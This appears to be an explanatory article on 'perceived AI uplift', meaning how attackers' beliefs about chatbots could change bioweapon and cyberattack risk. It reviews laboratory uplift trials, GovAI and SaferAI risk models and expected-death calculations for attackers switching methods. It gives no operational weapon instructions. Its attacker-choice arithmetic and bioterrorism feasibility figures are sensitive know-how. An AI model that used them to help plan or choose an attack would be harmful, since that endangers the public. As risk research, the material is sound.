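# Perceived AI uplift: how attackers' beliefs about AI can change risk when measured gains are small

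## What perceived uplift means and how it differs from measured uplift

Perceived uplift is the gain that a person believes artificial intelligence (AI) gives them, or would give them, at some task, whatever the real gain. The idea matters for research on AI misuse, especially research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where researchers have mostly asked how much better people perform with AI than without it. They call that gain uplift. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Even if a trial finds that a chatbot adds little to what people can do with a search engine, the chatbot could still add to the danger through what people do because they think it helps.

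Two people may have the same schooling, savings, wish to do harm and access to a chatbot, but different beliefs about what the chatbot can do. One thinks of it as a faster search engine, while the other is convinced that it can guide an untrained person through making a weapon far beyond their skills. Testing what they can do, with or without the chatbot, would give the same result for both. Yet the second person may start a project that the first would never consider. If the conviction is false, the project will probably fail, and it may use up months that would otherwise have gone into a stabbing or a shooting. But it may also go on long enough to hurt someone, or have a better chance of success than the trials suggested.

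### How a trial measures uplift

Measured uplift is how much better people perform with AI than a comparison group with other resources, usually the internet. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and use the difference in average results to estimate the effect of AI access. Random assignment is essential because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't, so a difference between users and non-users could be partly due to those advantages.

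*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices, people with little or no training in the work, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the same internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. On the main measure, completion of the three central tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

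A figure like that means little unless we know who took part, which AI they had, what the comparison group had, and what counted as success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers fix all of these before they collect data. It also objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, when AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is fair, so measured uplift here can be zero or negative.

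Measured uplift also depends on whether the comparison group works without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built into them and that volunteers in the comparison group can use a chatbot at home after hours. Either one makes the two groups more alike and moves the uplift estimate towards zero, even though the AI is as helpful as before.

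An estimate of measured uplift can also include some of the effect of belief on effort. Hong and colleagues could hide group assignments from their assessors but not from the participants, who knew whether they had a chatbot. People with AI may try harder because they think the researchers expect them to do better. People without it may become discouraged, or may work harder to prove they can manage. *Principles and Guidelines* treats all of these effects as threats to a trial's validity.

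Such a trial measures uplift among people who are already trying, so it cannot capture how belief affects the decision to begin. Hong and colleagues advertised for volunteers, paid them by the hour, and gave them the tasks and an equipped laboratory. No participant had to decide alone that producing a virus was feasible and worth the trouble.

### Expectation before use and judgement during use

Perceived uplift can be higher than measured uplift, lower, or about the same, and it can change as a person gains experience. What someone expects before using AI for a task can affect whether they start. That expectation may come from news reports, advertising, friends, or success with AI at an easier task. Once they are using it, they form a judgement based partly on whether its advice works, and this can affect whether they carry on.

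Hong and colleagues asked AI users how much the models had helped them, and asked internet users how much the models would have helped. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users' estimates fell and the internet users' estimates rose.

The distinction has a basis in older psychology research. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, proposed that people's confidence in their own ability governs whether they attempt something difficult, how much effort they put in, and how long they persist when it goes badly. Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, added that these judgements influence which activities people choose, "whether accurate or faulty", so even a mistaken belief can lead someone to start a project.

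Bandura's theory also distinguishes outcome expectations from efficacy expectations. An outcome expectation is the belief that a course of action would produce a certain result, and an efficacy expectation is the belief that one could carry out that course of action oneself. Someone may be sure that a chatbot's instructions are correct but seriously doubt that they could follow them. On Bandura's account, their confidence in the instructions doesn't influence their behaviour while that doubt remains. So a high opinion of AI is not enough to make someone attempt an attack unless they also believe they could carry it out with AI's help.

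Bandura's theory applies only partly to attackers. He wrote that expectation alone does not produce performance when the component skills are missing, and that people leave undone many things they could easily do because they have no incentive. A belief about AI will not give someone a motive for murder. The 1977 paper also rests largely on the treatment of phobias, which is very different from a clandestine weapons project because the feared activity is safe and persistence brings real mastery. The paper does suggest that when people with inflated expectations attempt a hard task, repeated failure lowers their confidence, especially when it comes early. People with weak convictions lose them quickly, while those with strong convictions keep going despite the evidence.

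### Intent, capability and four choices

Risk analysts usually split the likelihood of an attack into intent and capability. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines capability as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective, and names adversary capability and adversary intent as the two elements analysts commonly consider when estimating the likelihood of terrorist attacks. An adversary may have the intent without the capability, but only an actor with both counts as a threat. The split is useful because each element without the other is common and mostly harmless. Universities train many biologists who have no wish to hurt anyone, and many people with violent fantasies lack the skill to culture cells. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that the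 risk depends on what a model can do and on its users' expertise, intent, and access to laboratories and materials.

Measured uplift belongs on the capability side of this split. But analysts can't study capability and intent entirely separately, because people form intentions partly on the basis of what they think they can do. The US National Cancer Institute's *Self-Efficacy*, a guide for researchers on health behaviour, describes confidence in one's own ability as a direct predictor of both intention and behaviour.

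Security planners have long tried to prevent attacks by lowering attackers' confidence. The DHS lexicon counts fences, border patrols and checkpoints as deterrents because they affect an adversary's "confidence of success" and so make an attempt less likely. A checkpoint can have this effect even if it never catches anyone. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that makes a weapon seem feasible could raise an adversary's confidence and make an attempt more likely. The lexicon does not draw this inference, and it predates modern chatbots by more than a decade. The two effects also need not be equal in size, since greater confidence wouldn't motivate someone who has no interest in attacking.

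A belief about AI could change four of a would-be attacker's choices, most obviously whether to attack at all. Someone who attempts an attack only because they believe AI makes it feasible is a new entrant.

Perceived uplift could also change how much money and time an attacker spends, though it is hard to predict whether they would spend more or less. Someone who thinks AI has made a project realistic may put savings into equipment, while someone who thinks AI replaces a hired specialist may budget less than the work requires.

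Perceived uplift can also affect how much risk an attacker takes. An attacker who trusts a chatbot's assurances may handle dangerous materials less carefully or make less effort to avoid the police. Either might make the attack more likely to hurt bystanders early or end in an arrest.

The last choice is which weapon to pursue. A person already set on violence can give up a method they would have mastered for one they will not master. This substitution is the main reason to think false confidence in AI could reduce harm. DHS describes something similar as "threat shifting", in which an adversary responds to a deterrent by delaying the attack, picking another target, adding resources or changing the method. Perceived uplift could prompt similar changes without any new obstacle.

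### False affordances and tacit knowledge

A chatbot can appear to offer help that it can't give, which design theory calls a false affordance. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, such as a tree to climb or shelter from a predator. Donald Norman brought the idea into design in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) and drew attention to perceived affordances, the uses that people think an object has, which may differ from its actual uses. William Gaver fully separated the two in *Technology Affordances* (1991). He called a use hidden if it exists but isn't visible, and he called an affordance false if an object appears to have a use that it lacks. A pull handle on a door that opens only by pushing is a familiar example of a false affordance.

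Chatbots are prone to false affordances because people usually judge advice by signs such as fluency, detail and confidence, which chatbot answers have whether or not they are right. Someone who pulls a misleading door handle finds out at once, but a novice who follows bad advice on a long technical project may not find out for weeks, and may then blame their own clumsiness. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Perceived uplift is a belief that may be correct, whereas a false affordance is one source of incorrect belief.

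When good written advice doesn't produce working results, the usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and mostly learned by doing. Cooks and laboratory technicians both have it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay by Jia, Bostock and Mak, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds: expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been, bodily skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge held collectively by people who work together. Tacit knowledge can lead perceived uplift to exceed measured uplift, because someone who reads clear instructions can't easily see what the instructions omit.

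Researchers disagree about how large the barrier is. Chan and colleagues read the controlled laboratory studies as evidence that tacit knowledge and physical execution are still substantial obstacles. Jia and colleagues reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers both manual techniques that beginners learn in days or weeks and diagnostic judgement that takes years, which makes it seem harder to acquire than many of the skills it includes. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

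*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, used transcripts from the trial by Hong and colleagues. It re-examined one task that novices had seemed to fail for lack of hands-on skill. Of the 60 AI users who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 followed a plan in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had gone wrong at a step that needed only a computer, where the models had often given bad advice. The 41% success rate among people with a workable plan may overstate how well novices in general would do, because those who found the right plan may also have been more capable. Still, the analysis attributes part of the failure to the models rather than to the novices' lack of hands-on skill. The barrier could therefore weaken sooner, because developers can correct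 a model's errors faster than novices can acquire years of practice.

### Small uplift at a particular date

"Small measured uplift" describes particular models, tasks and users at a particular time, and may not hold for others. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models with novices at a laboratory bench, and they caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is uncertain even for those conditions. Their pooled estimate is that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

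Measured uplift also varies with the task and the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports this as a 4.16-fold gain, but the confidence interval it gives is for an odds ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies, including a controlled trial that found an uplift ratio of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together. It also lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had ten participants, and its results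 leaned towards the AI group but were inconclusive.

Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such figures directly because the studies range from written tests to bench work. The figures also become outdated as models change. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled the 2025 participants, and they expect that new trials could find greater uplift.

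Whether a belief about AI is an illusion therefore depends on when it is held and which model it is about. A novice who was certain in the summer of 2025 that they could complete the central laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help was very probably wrong. A novice who believes the same about a model from late 2026 may be less wrong, without having learned anything new. A trial of the older models cannot show how much less.

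## How a belief about AI could change the expected harm

Expected harm is the average loss that a kind of attack would cause each year over a long run of years. It can be small even for a terrible weapon, if hardly anyone tries to use it or nearly everyone who tries fails. Analysts estimate it by multiplying simpler quantities, and four are enough here:

*expected harm = people × attempt rate × success rate × harm per success*

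Suppose two people a year attempt an attack, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 100 people. The expected harm is two deaths a year. A chatbot that raised the success rate to 2% would double the expected harm to four deaths. A chatbot that gave no practical help but persuaded two more people a year to try would have the same effect, as long as the newcomers were as able as the others. An uplift trial could detect the higher success rate, but not the extra attempts.

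The attempt rate depends on how likely people think they are to succeed. Righetti (2025) argues in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, that someone who expects a 1% chance of success after a year's work is less likely to try than someone who expects a 20% chance after three months. The success rate depends on what people can actually do. Belief also has some influence, since confident people may work longer, spend more or take less care, but bad advice won't work however confident they are.

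The expected harm also depends on who a belief persuades, not only how many, because newcomers may be less able than the people who were already trying. If the two extra attackers in the example succeed only 0.1% of the time, they add 0.2 deaths a year, so doubling the attempt rate raises the expected harm by 10%. Multiplying the new attempt rate by the old success rate would predict a rise of 100%.

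### Switching to a more ambitious attack

Some people would attack regardless of what they believed about AI. For them, a belief about AI matters mainly if it changes the method they choose. None of the published risk models discussed below works through this case, but the calculation is short.

Suppose an attacker is certain to attack, wants only to maximise the expected number of deaths, and faces the same costs whichever method they choose. A simple attack has a 50% chance of killing five people, or 2.5 expected deaths. An ambitious attack would kill 10,000 people if it worked, so it has the same expected deaths if its chance of success is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Below that break-even point, choosing the ambitious attack over the simple one lowers the expected number of deaths.

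Now suppose the true chance is 0.01%. An attacker who knew this would choose the simple attack. An attacker who believes that AI has raised the chance to 1% expects 100 deaths from the ambitious attack and switches to it. The ambitious attack would actually cause one death on average, 1.5 fewer than the simple attack, so the mistaken belief reduces the expected harm.

This holds beyond the example, because an attacker who chooses purely by expected deaths and has accurate beliefs always picks the option with the most expected deaths. A mistaken belief can only lower that number or leave it unchanged. Overconfidence lowers it when the break-even point lies between the true chance of success and the believed one. Otherwise the choice stays the same. Someone who mistakes a 0.01% chance for 0.02% still prefers the simple attack, and someone who mistakes 1% for 20% would have chosen the ambitious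 attack anyway.

The break-even point falls steeply as the weapon becomes more destructive:

| Deaths if the ambitious attack succeeds | Success rate at which it matches the simple attack |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.025% |
| 2.5 million | 0.0001% |

So false confidence is most likely to save lives when it leads an attacker to choose a difficult weapon of moderate power, such as a poison that would kill 20 people if the attack fully succeeded. If the weapon could kill millions, switching to it lowers expected deaths only if the true success rate is below about one in a million. It would be very hard to show that a novice's chances are that low.

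### What reverses the result

Real attackers do not simply maximise deaths, and several of the example's other assumptions can fail too. The most important is that the attacker would have attacked anyway. A new entrant, who would not otherwise have attacked, has no simpler attack to give up, so any chance of success they have adds to the expected harm.

A widely shared belief in AI could produce both new entrants and people who switch methods. If the true success rate of the ambitious attack is 0.01%, each switch prevents 1.5 deaths on average and each new entrant adds one, so expected deaths rise only if there are more than three new entrants for every two switchers. If the true rate is 0.02%, each switch prevents only 0.5 deaths and each new entrant adds two, so one new entrant offsets four switchers. A modest improvement in what AI can really do could therefore cause a belief that had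 been reducing expected deaths to increase them.

An attacker's earlier belief may also have been too pessimistic. Suppose the ambitious attack really has a 0.1% chance of success, which means ten expected deaths, but the attacker has always thought such weapons hopeless. Publicity about AI then convinces them that the chance is 20%. The new belief is further from the truth than the old one, but it raises expected deaths from 2.5 to ten because the attacker switches to the ambitious attack. Once they switch, the change in expected deaths depends on whether the true chance is above or below the break-even point, not on how wrong their belief is.

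It is also unrealistic to assume that both attacks take the same time and money. An attacker might know that the ambitious attack would cause more expected deaths and still decline it, because it would take two years and all their savings. If they come to think the chance of success is 10% when it is 0.1%, they may decide that the attack is worth the time and money. Expected deaths again rise from 2.5 to 10, but this time the attacker's original belief was accurate. The switch can also prevent more harm when the ambitious attack takes more time and money, because a long project gives the police more time to notice it and may use up resources that would have paid for several simple attacks.

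The success rate may also improve during the project. Righetti estimates that of the would-be bioterrorists who put in a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He bases these figures on past plots, a survey of forecasters and comparisons with ordinary commitments such as diets and gym memberships. The plausible range for a full year is 2% to 30%. If most people stop early, a false belief that keeps someone working could give them time to learn skills they would otherwise never have acquired. In the example, practice would only need to raise their chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%. Those who give up may return to a simpler weapon, in which case the false belief has only delayed an attack. Righetti notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after failing with biological agents.

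The basic formula also ignores harm from failed attempts. A toxic leak can injure neighbours, and an accident with a contagious agent could be as deadly as a deliberate release. With a true success rate of 0.01%, a switch no longer reduces expected deaths if failed projects kill an average of 1.5 people each. Most failed projects would probably kill nobody, so an average that high would require rare but very serious accidents.

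Finally, a society may regard one attack that kills 10,000 people as worse than 2,000 attacks that kill five each. Suppose it gives each death in the large attack three times the weight. At a success rate of 0.01%, the ambitious attack then causes three expected weighted deaths, compared with 2.5 for the simple one. The switch is worse by that society's standards, although it lowers the expected number of deaths. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain level. If that level is 1,000 deaths, any switch to the ambitious attack raises the risk, as long as its chance of success is above zero.

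### A worked example: GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti's model quantifies attempts and ability for one kind of catastrophe, an epidemic started by a "lone wolf". In the model, a lone wolf is an individual or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic is one that causes more than 10,000 deaths. The model compares a baseline with a scenario in which AI helps with planning and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce a virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. Hong and colleagues found no such gain among the novices in their test of mid-2025 AI models.

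Righetti divides potential attackers by education and counts only those with enough money for the equipment. Where the AI scenario changes a value, an arrow marks the change:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could produce a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
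| Could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The model then assumes a 20% chance that an attack by someone who clears all these hurdles becomes an epidemic. The summary table labels the row on practical obstacles as the share who would be caught or stopped. An earlier table gives similar figures as success rates, so the calculations here treat the summary table's figures as the share who succeed.

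The attempt rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate, is the share of people who would put at least a month's effort into such a weapon in a given year. The AI scenario doubles this rate for everyone except the PhDs because, according to a footnote, more people might be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. The footnote is about people who are right about AI, but its reasoning also applies to people who are wrong, because they too decide based on what they expect.

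Righetti offers no data for the size of the increase, but the model's baseline allows a rough check. In the baseline, PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. In the AI scenario, graduates become 11 times as likely as before to succeed in the laboratory but only twice as likely to try, which seems cautious by comparison. One reason given for the baseline gap in attempts is that better prospects make people more willing to try. Another is that PhDs are more aware that such weapons are an option. If awareness explains most of the gap, a doubling may be reasonable.

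The effect of each change follows from simple multiplication. In the baseline, about 20,000 PhDs could carry out the attack (150,000 × 20% × 67%), along with about 66,000 graduates and 66,000 others. Applying each group's attempt rate gives 0.0087 attempts a year by people able to succeed, or roughly one every 115 years. A fifth of those would start an epidemic, so the yearly probability is about 0.17%. Another version of the summary table puts the share of non-specialists who overcome the practical obstacles at 26% instead of 33%, and the last column uses that figure:

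| What changes | Yearly probability (33%) | Yearly probability (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Attempt rate of graduates and others doubles | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| Attempt rate of PhDs doubles | 0.29% | 0.28% |
| Laboratory ability rises as in the AI scenario | 0.81% | 0.69% |
| Laboratory ability rises, and the attempt rate of graduates and others doubles | 1.38% | 1.14% |

Righetti's published results differ a little because they are medians from simulations that vary every input. The medians are 0.15% a year in the baseline and 1.05% in the AI scenario. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

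In this model, a change in belief without a change in ability has a small effect. Doubling the attempt rate of graduates and others adds about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly probability, while the improvement in laboratory ability adds 0.64 points. The attempt rate would have to rise 13-fold to add as much as that improvement.

Belief matters much more once ability has improved. The same doubling of attempts then adds 0.57 percentage points, about 11 times as much as before. Righetti finds a similar interaction in a separate analysis of science and engineering graduates. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise. People who overestimate AI's help may therefore be most dangerous once AI has become useful.

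The effect of belief alone is small because the model counts only attempts by people who are able to succeed. If all graduates and others attempted such weapons at the rates in the table, they would make about 2.6 attempts a year, but only about one in a thousand of those attempts would come from someone able to succeed. A false belief that persuaded only people who could not succeed would leave the yearly probability at 0.17%, however many of them it persuaded. Their failed attempts might still cause accidents or divert them from simpler attacks, but the model includes neither effect.

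A belief about AI adds most to the expected harm when it leads capable people to attempt an attack after something had deterred them, perhaps because they underrated their own skill or expected the work to take too long. People with PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, yet doubling their attempt rate adds more than twice as much to the yearly probability as doubling everyone else's. Specialists are probably better than novices at recognising bad advice from a chatbot, so false confidence may be less common among them. But they could decide to act because they correctly believe that AI would save them some time. The AI scenario leaves out this effect because it keeps their attempt rate fixed.

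The model's figures also weaken the case that switching to a more ambitious attack lowers harm, at least for epidemics. For a randomly chosen person in the least qualified group, the baseline chance of causing an epidemic is 0.1% × 33% × 20%, or about one in 15,000. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which makes about 165 expected deaths per attempt, compared with 2.5 for the simple attack in the earlier example. By these figures, even an unqualified attacker who switched from a shooting to a virus would greatly increase the expected harm. However, the one-in-15,000 chance is an average across a few able people and many who have no chance. If false confidence mainly attracts people who cannot do the work, their true chance could be far lower, but it would have to be below one in a million for the switch to reduce expected deaths.

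### How well anyone can estimate the attempt rate

The attempt rate is among the hardest inputs to estimate, and Righetti compares several methods. Past cases of people who pursued biological weapons, and might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could, suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests about 0.1. Estimates based on the number of people with relevant extremist beliefs range from 0.00002 to 0.01, and Righetti treats them as a lower bound.

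In a survey, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave answers for science graduates ranging from 0.01 to 100 per million. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, so Righetti treats those answers as an upper bound and uses 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model, and the median superforecaster's range for the same group was about three times higher, from 0.01 to 1. Even if a belief about AI doubled the true rate, the new rate would still fall well within either range.

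A doubling also might not show up in public records, which miss many attempts that fail or that attackers abandon. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people with the intention was above ten a year. Publicity can also change the rate quickly, as with copycat shootings, but it doesn't always. Righetti cites research suggesting that even COVID-19 did not make Islamic State and al-Qaeda pay more attention to biological weapons.

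### Willingness to attack in other risk models

The idea that AI could affect attackers' willingness as well as their ability predates modern chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that cheaper and more scalable AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, let existing attackers strike more often, and make more targets worth attacking. They added that AI could make people more willing to attack by increasing anonymity and psychological distance. For example, someone who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim, and may expect less trauma and a lower risk of capture.

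That mechanism depends partly on belief, since people can be wrong about whether the police will trace them, but it does not require the attacker to think AI makes success more likely. If people wrongly believe they are anonymous, more of them could attempt attacks, and they could be easier to arrest.

In a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues calculate the number of attempted attacks per year by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. They then multiply this total by the probability of success and the damage per successful attack, and apply the method to nine types of cyberattack. "Volume uplift" is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it. If 100 groups would each attempt ten attacks a year without AI, and 120 groups would each attempt 15 with it, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,800 and volume uplift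 is 1.8.

"Efficacy uplift" is the corresponding ratio for the probability of success, and it needs to be read together with volume uplift. If false confidence doubled the number of attempts but the extra attempts had no chance of success, volume uplift would be 2, efficacy uplift would be 0.5, and the number of successful attacks would not change. Defenders would still have to deal with twice as many attempts.

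Murray and colleagues recognise that attackers' expectations could matter. They write that AI may encourage new attackers to attempt attacks they would not have tried before, and that a higher success rate may attract more attackers. In their results, volume uplift is largest for phishing by amateurs and for data breaches by low-level criminals. The number of attempts per attacker is not the largest driver of change in any of the nine models, partly because more attacks increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure.

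Estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are much less certain than estimates of success rates. Nine cybersecurity experts who assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, disagreed far more about these three quantities. Some said that technical skill was not the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, since one well-known group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its partners. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available code. The experts also found it hard to judge whether existing groups would want to attack more often if they could. For the other eight scenarios, the figures come from language models simulating experts. In the one scenario where the two could be compared, the models' estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% below the human ones.

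In some of the models, AI can also make attackers less effective. The estimated risk from espionage by leading states and from ransomware attacks on large companies was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools could mislead attackers and create extra work. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how the language models expressed uncertainty, so the drop is weak evidence that AI hindered attackers.

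Their method estimates the number of attackers from AI's scores on technical tests, so it would miss a change in belief that was not connected to a change in ability. An exaggerated reputation could attract many newcomers without changing the estimate. Volume uplift also cannot be calculated when nobody currently attempts the attack, because that would mean dividing by zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. In such cases, an analyst has to estimate the new number of attempts directly.

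In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying attempt rate, success rate and severity. They argue that AI-assisted planning makes more people capable of an attack, because it offers advice that adapts to the user without the risk of confiding in another person. On the probability scale used by British intelligence analysts, they rate a resulting rise in the attempt rate as a "realistic possibility" in the near term and "likely or probable" as AI advances. These ratings describe how likely a rise is, but not how large it would be.

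The model has no separate term for attackers' beliefs, and its treatment of skill shows why one would be useful. Kempkey and colleagues judge that combat training in war zones is unlikely to raise the attempt rate, because it improves execution but does not change motivation. Yet training may also make people more confident that an attack would work, which could lead some who already had the motive to try. They do expect AI-assisted planning to increase attempts, although motivation would still limit the number. They also note that bomb-making manuals have been easy to obtain for decades without causing a wave of sophisticated attacks, which they attribute to the difficulty of carrying out the instructions. Manuals cannot answer questions or reassure a doubtful reader as a chatbot can, so this precedent may understate AI's effect on confidence. It does show, however, that easy access to instructions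 need not lead to many more serious attempts.

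## Trials that recorded both what AI users achieved and what they believed

A few trials have measured how AI affected people's performance and also asked them what effect they thought it had. None of the participants was planning harm, but the results show how far perceived uplift can differ from measured uplift, and whether experience narrows the gap. The biology trials matter most because their tasks resemble parts of a weapons project. Studies of programmers and test-takers help show whether the same pattern appears outside biology.

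### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The trial lasted 39 four-hour sessions. Every participant took a four-hour course in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group, so the internet group knew roughly what help a chatbot could have given them.

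In the trial's main result, four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing a result like this.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

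Success rates on the individual tasks mostly favoured the AI group:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where AI users succeeded more often, about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

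Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model after seeing the results. It pools all five tasks, allows for differences in skill between participants, and produced the 1.4-fold estimate mentioned earlier. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI raised completion at all, even though slightly fewer AI users completed them.

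AI users also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. The results for each step are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, in the statistical model, the probability that AI users tended to get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

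More AI users also started the tasks. In molecular cloning, they first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. AI seems to have led people to start work without making their plans much better.

### How the participants' beliefs changed

Early in the trial, both groups rated chatbots as useful. On a scale from one to five, the internet group's average rating was 4.0 and the AI group's was 3.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second and eighth weeks, the researchers also asked participants how AI affected, or would have affected, their confidence of success, the time they needed and the number of attempts.

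Between those two surveys, the AI users' estimates fell and the internet users' estimates rose. The paper's text gives the direction of each change but not its size. These changes are evidence that the groups' opinions moved apart, but not that the AI users came to think the chatbots were useless.

Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to the chatbots' limits rather than to general weariness, because the two groups gave similar ratings of effort and frustration. Average frustration dropped over the eight weeks, from 5.1 to 4.1 in the AI group and from 5.1 to 4.5 in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Heavier AI use did not clearly predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

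The rise in the internet group is harder to explain. After eight weeks of difficult work, participants may have found any untried alternative attractive. News may also have contributed, since OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

Someone deciding whether to begin a weapons project is in a similar position to the internet group. They have probably used chatbots for other things but not for this, so they have to imagine how much AI would help. If attackers' beliefs behave like the participants' beliefs, people who have not yet tried AI on the task will rate it most highly, and they will rate it lower after using it. Perceived uplift would then do more to get people to start than to keep them going. Two surveys in one trial are weak evidence for this, but the pattern is what Bandura's account of repeated early failure would predict.

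### What experts had expected

The forecasts that experts made before they learned the trial's results are also a record of perceived uplift, in people who knew far more than most attackers would. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

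| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The typical forecaster expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the trial found a difference of about one point in the other direction.

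The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual figures, mainly because they expected novices to do well with or without AI. Their medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it imply an increase of a third, close to the 1.32-fold gain that Hong and colleagues' model estimates for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists therefore seem to have misjudged the novices more than the AI, although dividing one median by another is a rough method and 17 virologists are a small sample.

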